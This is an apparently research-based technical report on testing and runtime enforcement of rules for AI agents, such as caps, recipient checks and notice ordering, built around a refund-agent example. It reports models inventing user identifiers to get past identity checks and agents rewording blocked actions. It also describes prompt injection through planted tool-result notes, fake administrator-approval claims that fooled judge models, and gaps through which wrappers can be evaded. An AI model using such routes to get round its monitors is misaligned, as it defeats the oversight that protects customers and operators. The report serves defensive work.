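∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is 1/2, so a system that has run for a year without failing has even odds of lasting another year.

The same formula holds approximately when counting cases instead of hours. After 1,000 clean trials, the refund agent has about a 0.1% chance of handling a year's million cases without a failure. After a million clean trials, it has a 50% chance, and it would need 19 million to reach 95%.

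Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is unrealistic because it gives very little weight to low failure rates. So they worked out what an engineer would have to believe beforehand for a short test to be convincing. In one of their examples, the system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and it is tested for only 1,000 hours without failing. An engineer who puts the chance at 50% after the test must have put it at 45.8% before, so the test adds about four percentage points.

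### What prior evidence can add

A good record with similar products is one source of prior belief, but a short record does not justify much confidence. Under the same flat prior that gave an agent a 1 in 12 chance of failing after ten clean actions, the next product has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting the requirement after n earlier products have met it, or 86% after five. This assumes that the next agent resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it is built on a new model. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

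In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior, and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how many more test runs this caution can require. To be 99% sure that the next 46 runs will be clean, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 clean runs. An assessor who specifies only that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of failure rate needs 46,861. A single failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320.

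The method is more generous when there is good reason to think the software may have no faults at all. Let θ be the prior probability that the violation rate is exactly zero, with nothing assumed about the rate otherwise. Salako and Muhammad's formula then implies that, after n clean runs, the chance of another n clean runs is at least

2√θ / (1 + √θ)

The chance is at least 83% if θ is 50%, and at least 97% if θ is 90%. Short tests still add little. If θ is 50%, 1,000 clean runs raise the guaranteed chance of a million clean runs from 50% to only 50.2%. A single failure proves that the software is not perfect, and the guarantee drops to zero.

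A substantial θ is hard to justify for a language model. Sampling gives every token some probability unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, so a model that can write email addresses can usually write a wrong one. The argument suits a short program that checks each address against a list, which an engineer can inspect or even prove correct. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs also have limits, because they apply to a formal description of the system and not to the system in the real world.

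Old evidence can also carry over to a new setting if the assessor has grounds to think the new setting is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving vehicles, in which the assessor starts 80% confident that the failure rate is low enough. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, the assessor's confidence is 84.4% with no earlier evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting. Adding more old scenarios hardly helps, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit the result. A retailer whose provider has just replaced the model would struggle to justify assuming that the new model is no worse.

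### Staged release and less reliance on the agent

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release a system in stages and use each safe stage to justify the next. Under the flat prior, 10,000 clean cases give the refund agent a 91% chance of handling the next 1,000 without a violation. The retailer could let the agent handle those 1,000 while staff handle the rest, and then enlarge the stage. The chance of getting from 10,000 to a million cases without a violation is still only 1%. Staging limits how many customers a fault affects, provided the retailer detects the first violation promptly.

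In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results had become more important. They also rejected the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The refund agent's 3 million trials, for example, might take four days, but the retailer would also need a realistic case for each trial and a judge that would not miss the one disclosure among them.

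Regulators of critical software have handled this limit differently. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discussed in 1993 required good development practice instead of setting a numerical limit on software errors, because no method could confirm that software met one. Under UK nuclear guidance of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate backup systems. For Rule B, the nuclear approach would mean assuming that the agent will sometimes try to email the wrong person, and making something other than the agent responsible for stopping the message.

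## What a deterministic wrapper can guarantee

A wrapper sits between the agent and its tools, and allows, blocks or changes each proposed action before it takes effect. For some rules, it can guarantee that no sequence of actions passing through it breaks the encoded rule, whatever the agent proposes. Testing the agent cannot provide the same guarantee, however many trials are run.

To prove this, let h be the list of actions that have taken effect so far, and let a be the action the agent now proposes. The wrapper allows a only if h followed by a obeys the rule.

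1. At the start the list is empty, and the rule holds.
2. If the wrapper blocks a, the list stays the same, so the rule still holds.
3. If the wrapper allows a, the longer list has just passed the check, so the rule still holds.

By induction, the rule holds after every step. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its proposals, so it contains no probabilities. It applies to an agent that acts at random, one that an attacker has tricked, and one whose provider has replaced the model.

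The guarantee limits which actions the agent can take, but not how often it chooses badly among them. Under a cap of £100 per customer per day, the agent can still pay £90 to someone who is owed nothing, or refuse a customer who is owed £90. If the retailer's million cases all come from different customers, the cap still allows up to £100 million a year in wrongly paid refunds.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) encodes the checkable parts of three customer-service rulebooks in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and tests five models with and without the resulting wrapper. The agents made at least 33 calls that violated the encoded rules when they ran without the wrapper, and none with it. But a judge model that compared the agents' calls with the full rulebooks still flagged 5.6% of runs with the wrapper, down from 9.7% without it. When the wrapper also explained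 its refusals, the judge flagged 6.5% of runs. An audit of those flagged runs found mistakes by the judge, requirements that nobody had encoded, and false records of customer consent.

The same wrapper checks only tool calls, so a refund agent behind it could still promise a customer £500 in the chat. In a separate test with simulated attackers, attacks that did harm through the agent's written replies succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the wrapper and 41.0% without it.

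### Conditions for the guarantee

The proof holds only if every relevant action passes through the wrapper, the agent cannot alter the wrapper or its records, and the encoded rule is the right one. A US government security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, similarly requires software that enforces access rules to be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing".

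Gaps in coverage are easy to overlook. If the agent can also issue store credit, a cap that counts only card refunds will not limit what a customer receives. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that must not send messages after reading a file. The program may have many ways to send them, some of them deeply buried, and the encoded rule has to cover them all. Blocking a call can also create a gap. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports that in one tested guard, a block could change whether the agent's next sensitive call received the usual check.

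Protecting the wrapper's records includes protecting the facts it relies on. If the wrapper takes the customer's identity from the agent's request, the agent can evade the cap by naming someone else. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that models invented user identifiers to get past an identity check. Sankar and colleagues' wrapper reads such facts from the company's databases and never treats text in a tool result as evidence, so a planted note that "the customer has already approved this" has no effect.

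The records must also be current. Suppose a customer has already received £60 under the £100 cap, and the agent requests two more refunds of £40 at the same moment. If both checks run before the system records either payment, both refunds pass and the customer receives £140. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by recording each allowed call before running it. If a call times out and its outcome is unknown, the record stays, so a retry cannot spend the same allowance twice.

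Encoding the rule correctly requires decisions that no proof can check. Someone has to decide whether "customer" means a person or an account, and which time zone sets the start of the day. If a decision is wrong, the wrapper will allow the same violation every time.

### Which rules blocking can enforce

Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. In symbols, if an infinite sequence of actions x breaks the rule P, then

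∃n ∀y: x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P

meaning that after some number of actions n, every possible continuation y also breaks the rule. A refund above the cap is a violation as soon as the agent pays it. A rule that a seller must eventually provide the service a customer has paid for is different, because however long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver tomorrow. A monitor that knows only the past can never establish that the seller has broken this rule.

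The later paper *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analysed edit automata, monitors that can also hold actions back and release them later. They can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as a rule that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back all the program's actions until the audit happens, and meanwhile sends the program false reports that they have succeeded.

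That pretence is hard for a monitor to maintain when it wraps an agent. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide to undo the sending. A refund agent often needs a reply from the customer or the payment service before it can take its next step.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three minutes after a failed login, because it can block the attempt. It cannot enforce a rule that every request must be answered within three minutes, because the violation occurs when the clock ticks, which the monitor cannot prevent. A rule that customers must receive a notice within 24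 hours of complaining would be unenforceable for the same reason.

### The theorem in *What Can Be Enforced?*

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this work to AI agents that take irreversible actions, such as sending emails and making payments. Its main theorem uses two requirements from the earlier literature. A wrapper is sound if the executed actions never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it changes nothing when the agent's whole sequence of proposals follows the rule. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve for any safety property that allows the agent to do nothing, because the wrapper can block every action.

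For any rule P that at least one sequence of actions satisfies, Ray proves that

a deterministic wrapper can enforce P ⟺ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

Here "enforce" means enforce soundly and transparently, and Good(P) is the set of finite sequences that have not yet broken the rule. RA[T; Π] is the class of sets that can be recognised by a machine with a finite number of states, a few stored values, and a counter for each customer or other key. T is the set of tests the machine can make, such as comparing a counter with a fixed limit. Π is a list of yes/no questions that something outside the machine always answers correctly.

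The theorem assumes that the wrapper allows or blocks each action before it takes effect, based on the actions executed so far, and that blocking itself has no outside effect.

The induction above is the first half of the proof. The wrapper runs the machine and blocks any action that would take the machine into a violation. A compliant sequence contains no such action, so the wrapper blocks nothing in it.

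For the other half, suppose a wrapper enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden sequence x has no point of no return, so every beginning of x is also the beginning of a compliant sequence. If the agent proposes x one action at a time, the wrapper's input at each step could also have come from a compliant sequence, so transparency requires the wrapper to allow the action. It therefore lets all of x through, which contradicts soundness. The wrapper is also the machine that recognises Good(P), since a finite sequence is in that set exactly when the wrapper lets every action through unchanged.

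Ray shows that a wrapper can still enforce only safety properties even if it can make random choices. Allowing it to replace one action with another does not let it enforce more rules either.

### Rules A and C

A short program that an auditor could benchmark can enforce Rule A using only a counter. Let s(k, d) be the total refunded to customer k on day d, v the proposed refund and c the cap. The wrapper blocks the refund if s(k, d) + v > c. Otherwise it allows the refund and adds v to s(k, d). Each day has its own counter, so nothing needs resetting at midnight, but the date must come from a trusted clock, not the agent. Ray analyses almost the same rule, a daily limit on transfers to each recipient.

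A simple encoding also makes the rules easier to check before use. Ray proves that a program can determine whether a rule like this could ever block anything, as long as the counters only increase and are compared only with fixed limits. If the rule language includes two counters that can also decrease and be tested for zero, no program can determine this for every set of rules.

Whether blocking can enforce Rule C depends on its wording. If the rule is "every closed case must eventually receive a notice", blocking cannot enforce it without also obstructing compliant agents. If the wrapper allows a closure, the agent may never send the notice, but if it blocks the closure, it may obstruct an agent that would have sent the notice a minute later. Ray proves the equivalent result for a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed.

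The retailer's Rule C, "Do not close a case before sending the notice", is a safety property. The wrapper keeps one yes/no record for each case, changes it to "yes" when the notice goes out, and blocks closure until then. If the agent writes the notice itself, the wrapper also needs a judge.

An agent can comply with this version by never sending the notice and never closing the case, which leaves the customer waiting. To prevent that, the retailer needs software that acts on its own, such as a timer that sends the standard notice or passes the case to staff after two days.

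Schneider showed that monitors used together enforce all their rules at once, but they can also leave the agent with no way to finish. If the Rule B wrapper rejects a customer's new email address because it isn't on the approved list, the notice cannot go out, and the Rule C wrapper keeps the case open.

### Rule B and judges inside wrappers

Rule B depends on whether the retailer has approved the recipient, which code can check, and whether the email contains personal data, which code often can't determine. Blocking all emails to unapproved addresses makes the second check unnecessary, but it also prevents the agent from asking an unlisted courier about parcel collection times.

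To allow harmless emails to outsiders, the wrapper needs a judge. The judge gives each email a score, and the wrapper blocks those that score at or above a threshold θ. It can then make two kinds of error:

miss rate β = P(allowed | violation)

false-block rate α = P(blocked | compliant)

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other. The table uses Ray's synthetic judge. Its scores average 0 for compliant actions and 2.5 for violations, with a standard deviation of 1. The table assumes that in one year the agent proposes 100 emails that break Rule B and 10,000 harmless emails to outsiders.

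| Miss rate | False-block rate | Disclosures sent | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9% | 20 | 490 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 | 1,120 |
| 5% | 20% | 5 | 1,960 |
| 1% | 43% | 1 | 4,310 |
| 0.1% | 72% | 0.1 | 7,220 |

Neyman and Pearson's classical result shows that the best possible wrapper for a given miss rate blocks an email when the judge's evidence is sufficiently more probable if the email is a violation than if it is compliant. Ray notes that no combination of judges working from the same information can do better than this rule. More information can improve the result, but only if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from an untrusted tool result. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised call higher in 116 pairs, while one with 3 billion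 did so in 15 and scored the other 108 as ties.

If the wrapper includes a judge, the guarantee becomes statistical again, even if the wrapper's own code is deterministic. Making the judge repeatable doesn't help, because a repeatable judge that misses an email will miss it every time. The retailer still has to estimate the judge's miss rate from known violations, as it does for a judge that scores tests.

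Even so, an imperfect judge can greatly reduce the amount of testing. If the agent proposes a violation in a fraction p of cases, only once per case, and the judge misses a fraction β of violations, the rate of completed violations is p × β. Suppose the retailer wants to show that this rate is below one in a million. About 37,000 clean trials would show that p is below 1 in 10,000, and 368 sample violations, all caught by the judge, would show that β is below 1%, each at 97.5% confidence. Testing the agent alone would take almost 3 million clean trials. This shortcut works only if the sample violations resemble those the agent would propose and the agent behaves the same way with the wrapper as without it.

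### The calibration certificate

Ray describes a way to choose the threshold that comes with its own guarantee, using a method called conformal risk control. Let δ be the acceptable chance that a run includes a completed violation, and H the largest number of actions in a run. The tester has the judge score n known violations, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊(n + 1) δ / H⌋

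and the brackets mean rounding down. If k is 0, the wrapper blocks everything.

The method assumes that the known violations and any future one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally probable. Ignoring ties, a new violation's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of falling below the k-th lowest known score, and so getting through, is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ/H. Summed over H actions, this risk is at most δ, even if the actions within a run are not independent.

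With 99 known violations, a δ of 5% and one action per run, k is 5. With ten actions per run, k falls to 0, and the tester needs at least 199 known violations to avoid blocking everything. A δ of one in a million would require at least 999,999 known violations, even with one action per run. Calibrating on whole runs removes the division by H, the number of actions per run, but requires the runs to be exchangeable.

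The certificate also holds only on average over the calibration samples the tester might have drawn, so the threshold from any one sample can have a miss rate above the target.

Ray tried the procedure with 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The instructions comprised 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. With a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything, because only half of the attackers' goals were used for calibration, which was too few. With a target of 10%, a judge built on Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, which is above the target.

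These judges received only the instruction, not the conversation or tool results, which probably made the task harder. On 60 hand-made tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of compliant calls. The smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, met the target only by blocking every call.

Attackers break the exchangeability assumption because they write messages that differ from the calibration sample in whatever way fools the judge. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to each of the 35 attack instructions without changing the threshold. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested; results for the other three were inconclusive. Gemma's miss rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the certified risk grows from δ to δ +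 Hη, but Ray says that finding a reliable η for reworded text is an open problem. This attack cannot affect the refund cap because the cap's code never reads the message.

### How blocking changes what the agent does next

An agent usually keeps running after a block, and may ask for help, give up, or try something else. Further attempts cannot weaken the guarantee for Rule A, because the proof covers every sequence of proposals, but under Rule B each one gives the judge another chance to miss a violation. If the agent keeps rewording a blocked disclosure, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of missing each version, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 4.9%.

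Tests without the wrapper may not show how much useful work it will have to obstruct. Ray's proof uses two systems that behave identically as long as nothing blocks them. After a block, the first stops safely, but the second may propose a new violation, so it needs more blocking to stay safe. Records of unblocked runs and the judge's scores look the same for both systems, so no analysis of them can reveal this difference.

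A wrapper can block fewer compliant proposals at the same risk limit if it takes its own earlier blocks into account. Ray analysed a small artificial model in which a second proposal always gets the same score but is far more likely to be a violation if the blocked first one looked suspicious. With the risk limited to 5%, a wrapper that remembered the first score blocked an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, versus 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

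Ray also ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent through 949 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that contained hidden malicious instructions. The 7B judge had the more lenient threshold.

| Judge in the wrapper | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The improvement with the 7B judge was not statistically significant. The 3B judge stopped most attacks but cut completion of the office tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. No attack on those tasks succeeded even without a wrapper.

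In a rerun of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B judge, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7B judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a wrapper as proof that blocking steered the agent into them. Some may be due to chance, because the agent was not fully repeatable even at temperature zero. Without any wrapper, the number of successful attacks on the same tasks fell from 45 to 38 between the two experiments.

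Whether an agent reaches the authorised outcome after a block also depends on whether the block was correct. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, the agent reached that outcome after 12 of 13 blocks of unauthorised actions, but after none of the nine blocks of authorised actions.

The wording of the refusal also matters. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that agents ran into a second block in 70% of blocked cases when the message said only that the call was denied, and in 77% when there was no message. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, naming the broken rule and adding a hint reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Even then, agents later carried out only 9.1% of blocked actions properly, up from 5.5%.

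Sah and colleagues also found that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, in simulated airline and retail service. Agents completed the task after a rejection at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail cases. The checker rejected at least one action in up to 94% of runs, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The checker was itself a model, and after three rejections it accepted the agent's last proposal, so the unsafe completions are not evidence against a wrapper that always blocks rejected actions. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) warn that this result comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

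The retailer should therefore test the agent with the wrapper on and the refusal messages it will use in service. For Rules A and C, these tests mainly measure how many customers get stuck after a block. For Rule B, they also have to measure how many disclosures get past the judge.

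## How wrappers are built and how well they work

### Turning a written rule into code

Suppose the retailer's manual states Rule C as "Tell customers about their right to complain before closing their case." To enforce this with a wrapper, an engineer starts by listing the actions the rule covers. One tool closes cases, but merging two cases or marking one as a duplicate may close a case too. The wrapper also needs the case number and the case's record of notices.

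The engineer then writes the rule in a formal language. Several recent wrappers use Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from recorded facts. A Datalog version of Rule C could be

Deny(a) :- ClosesCase(a, k), not NoticeSent(k).

which means "block action a if it closes case k and there is no record of a notice for k".

The vague parts of the rule are now hidden inside NoticeSent. NoticeSent could mean that the mail server accepted the notice, that the notice arrived, or that the customer opened it. A notice in English may not count for a customer who wrote in Spanish. The manager accountable for the rule should decide these questions, and the engineer should record the answers next to the code.

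*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) computes facts directly from system records where it can, such as whether an approval is still outstanding. For facts that depend on the meaning of a text, a language model reads the text and picks from a fixed list of values. Ordinary code then decides, so the same facts always give the same verdict, but the model can still get a fact wrong. A standard notice avoids this problem for Rule C.

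Before using the rule, the engineer checks that it compiles, doesn't contradict other rules, and gives the right answer on old cases. Once deployed, the wrapper looks up the facts and evaluates the rules before each tool call. If it refuses a call, it gives the agent a reason.

### Rules written by a language model

Large rulebooks take a long time to code by hand. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated the work with a generator and critics. Their system translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and rulebook into Cedar, a language for access rules:

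1. A program works out from the tool descriptions which actions and data the rules can mention.
2. The generator, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts the rules.
3. Cedar's own software checks the draft for syntax errors, unknown data, conflicts and rules that have no effect. The generator gets up to three retries to fix any errors.
4. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the draft with the original text and sends back criticisms.

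Mondl and colleagues tested the result on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with patient records. The benchmark has no safety rules, so an earlier research team had written 88 and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl's team translated the same 88 rules into code and replayed recorded runs to see which runs the new code would block.

| Agent's setup | Ordinary runs blocked | Of those that tried to change a record | Adversarial runs blocked | Of those that tried to change a record |
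|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 30.3% | 89 of 89 | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Purpose-built tools | 57.7% | 79 of 84 | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Purpose-built tools and the 23 hand-coded rules | 55.7% | 85 of 86 | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues attribute the high block rates to broader coverage, since the runs in the last row had already satisfied the 23 hand-coded rules. But the generated code blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that tried to change a record, which could also mean it is too strict. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. If the recorded runs contain no confirmations, the confirmation rule blocks every change, safe or not. With purpose-built tools, the code also blocked 94 ordinary runs that never tried to change anything.

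The paper's coverage claim is hard to quantify. In the replays, 15 rules based on the written rulebook blocked at least one call, as did 14 rules that a model had separately transcribed from the earlier team's server code. Some rules may have covered situations that never arose, so 15 can't be taken as the full coverage. The study was designed to measure coverage, not whether the agent could still do its job, so the rate of wrongful blocks is unknown. A retailer using this approach should have people review a sample of blocked calls before the wrapper goes live.

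### What formal checking leaves unproved

Software can prove some properties of the finished rules. *ActGov* uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for a counterexample:

∃ r, v: Possible(r) ∧ Rules(r, v) ∧ ¬Safe(r, v)

Here r is a combination of facts, v is the verdict the rules give, and Safe is a property the developers want to hold. If the solver finds a combination that violates Safe, the developers have a specific case to fix. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every combination of facts the rules can describe.

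This proof compares one formal statement with another, but it cannot show that either matches the sentence in the manual. Suppose NoticeSent becomes true as soon as the mail server accepts a message. The solver can prove that no case closes without NoticeSent, but a customer will never receive the notice if the retailer has misspelt their address. The proof would also hold if the engineer had forgotten that merging cases can close them.

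Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, recommend checking that a translation has at least one formal rule for every written requirement and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. Both checks still rely on someone's reading of the text. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), verifying that a formal policy captures what people intended is an open research problem. For Rule C, the retailer could ask someone who has not seen the code to write test cases from the manual. Those cases might well include a bounced email or a merged case.

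### Single calls, histories of calls and side effects

Cedar checks each call separately and doesn't store earlier ones. That works well for Rule B's list of approved recipients, but other software has to supply the day's refund total for Rule A and the record of the notice for Rule C.

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE applies Datalog rules to the action and everything that led to it. It could enforce Rule B without judging an email's wording, by blocking any email that depends on a customer record from going to an outsider.

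That version of the rule would block far too much. FORGE treats everything the model writes as depending on every message it has been given, and the refund agent looks up an order in almost every case. After that, it could not email an unlisted courier about anything. Palumbo and colleagues measured this cost on AgentDojo, using an agent built on GPT-4o that received frequent reminders of the user's request. They compared four defences:

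| Defence added to the reminders | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Only tools selected in advance | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, checking the source of individual values | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, checking everything the agent has read | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The checks added little computing overhead. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, FORGE increased the average running time by less than 7% and the average cost by less than 4%. These figures don't include the effect on task completion. On AgentDojo, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 21 percentage points under the more lenient FORGE rules.

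Even a full history of calls may not show what an agent did if it can run its own programs, because one call may start a script that reads and sends many files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by observing what each command does. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests. It then translates the observed activity into 11 types of action, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against the rules. If the rules allow them all, Tether keeps the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both. Tether also gives each file a sensitivity label and copies the label whenever the agent copies the file, so a renamed copy of a customer list is still labeled sensitive.

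Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24 rules in Lean, including that data labelled secret never leaves the local machine. The proofs cover sequences of any length, but they assume that Tether has correctly translated the activity into the 11 types of action. When the researchers had another model try to defeat an early version of the system, 40% of its attempts succeeded. These attempts revealed gaps in how Tether traced commands, which the proofs could not have detected. After two rounds of fixes, no attempt succeeded.

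On two benchmarks of software and system administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 ordinary runs, or 4.7%. Auto Mode, a model-based monitor for the coding agent Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the ordinary runs. When the researchers gave Auto Mode Tether's rules, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the ordinary runs.

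Even if the 344 attacks were independent, Tether's miss rate could be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence. The team also refined Tether's rules using runs from the benchmarks, so results on new tasks may be worse. Much also falls outside Tether's scope. It cannot yet trace background processes or database queries in detail, though it can block them outright. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a file the agent was allowed to edit was harmful.

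| Design | What it checks | Guarantee | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar rules (Mondl and colleagues) | One call and the facts supplied with it | A call that the rules deny does not run | Blocked 253 of 259 ordinary runs that tried to change a record |
| FORGE | The call and the events that may have influenced it | Same, if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records the facts accurately | Under 7% more time on τ²-bench; 21 points fewer ordinary tasks completed on AgentDojo with the more lenient rules |
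| Tether | Changes to files and network requests | Seven proved properties, if Tether translates the activity correctly | Blocked 4.7% of ordinary runs; tracing slowed the experiments |

The refund agent has a short list of tools and cannot run programs, so it doesn't need Tether's approach. A history of its calls is enough to check Rules A and C.

### Warnings compared with blocking

A wrapper's designers also have to decide how firmly it responds to a violation. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, compared three settings with the same rules:

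- With no enforcement, the agent runs to the end and a program scores the log.
- With a warning, the wrapper blocks a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged.
- With escalating blocks, the agent cannot override the wrapper, which ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Seven models each made 360 runs in each setting. The tasks were procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls, such as "for each number in the list, call one tool if it is even and another if it is odd". The tools did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names, so a model could not guess the procedure from the names.

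The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run keeps:

C = 1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

The rule about the order of the whole sequence has a weight of 4, while rules about a tool's exact inputs have a weight of 1. Skipping a required step also counts as a violation. The table shows average compliance and the share of correct final answers, both in percent.

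| Model | Compliance: none | Warning | Blocks | Correct: none | Warning | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 98.9 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 | 82.9 | 79.9 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 | 89.1 | 72.4 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 | 96.1 | 87.7 | 50.8 | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 | 82.3 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 71.1 | 64.4 |
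| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 | 71.7 | 62.3 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 | 86.7 | 53.0 | 55.6 | 78.6 | 32.5 |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models. The share of correct answers rose for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but fell for the other five models, so the average rose by only two percentage points. Gemma-4-26B received most of the roughly 135,000 warnings, and the models overrode only about 2% of the total.

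With escalating blocks, all seven models gave fewer correct answers than with no enforcement, and three also had lower compliance. Stricter enforcement can lower the compliance score because a run that ends early leaves required steps undone. An agent stopped before it closes a case, however, has not broken Rule C. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a procedure halfway can do harm. For example, a refund agent might be stopped after it has paid the customer but before it has updated the order.

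Most violations concerned the order of steps. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the full sequence. When the wrapper enforced the prescribed order, it interrupted a way of working that usually produced the right answer. The retailer should therefore enforce an order only for rules that require one, such as Rule C.

The score can also be used in training. After Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, partly on this score, its compliance on the full benchmark rose from 56.2% to 77.5%, and its correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. Such training could reduce how often a wrapper has to intervene, but the model can still break the rules.

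### Whether checks raise task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested whether blocking forbidden actions also helps an agent finish its work in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the booking tools carry out any correctly formed request even if the airline's rules forbid it, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable ticket and get no error. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the failures they observed were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool returned an error.

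Four short programs read the database before a change and reject the change if it breaks a rule. They check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks five times with the checks and five times without.

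| | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Same, repeated with 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Tasks that succeeded all five times | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| Success on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| Success on the other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |

The gain of 12.4 percentage points has a 95% interval of 4.0 to 21.2. The small rise on the other 24 tasks could be due to chance. In one task, the simulated customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 trials, while agents without them did so at most once in 16.

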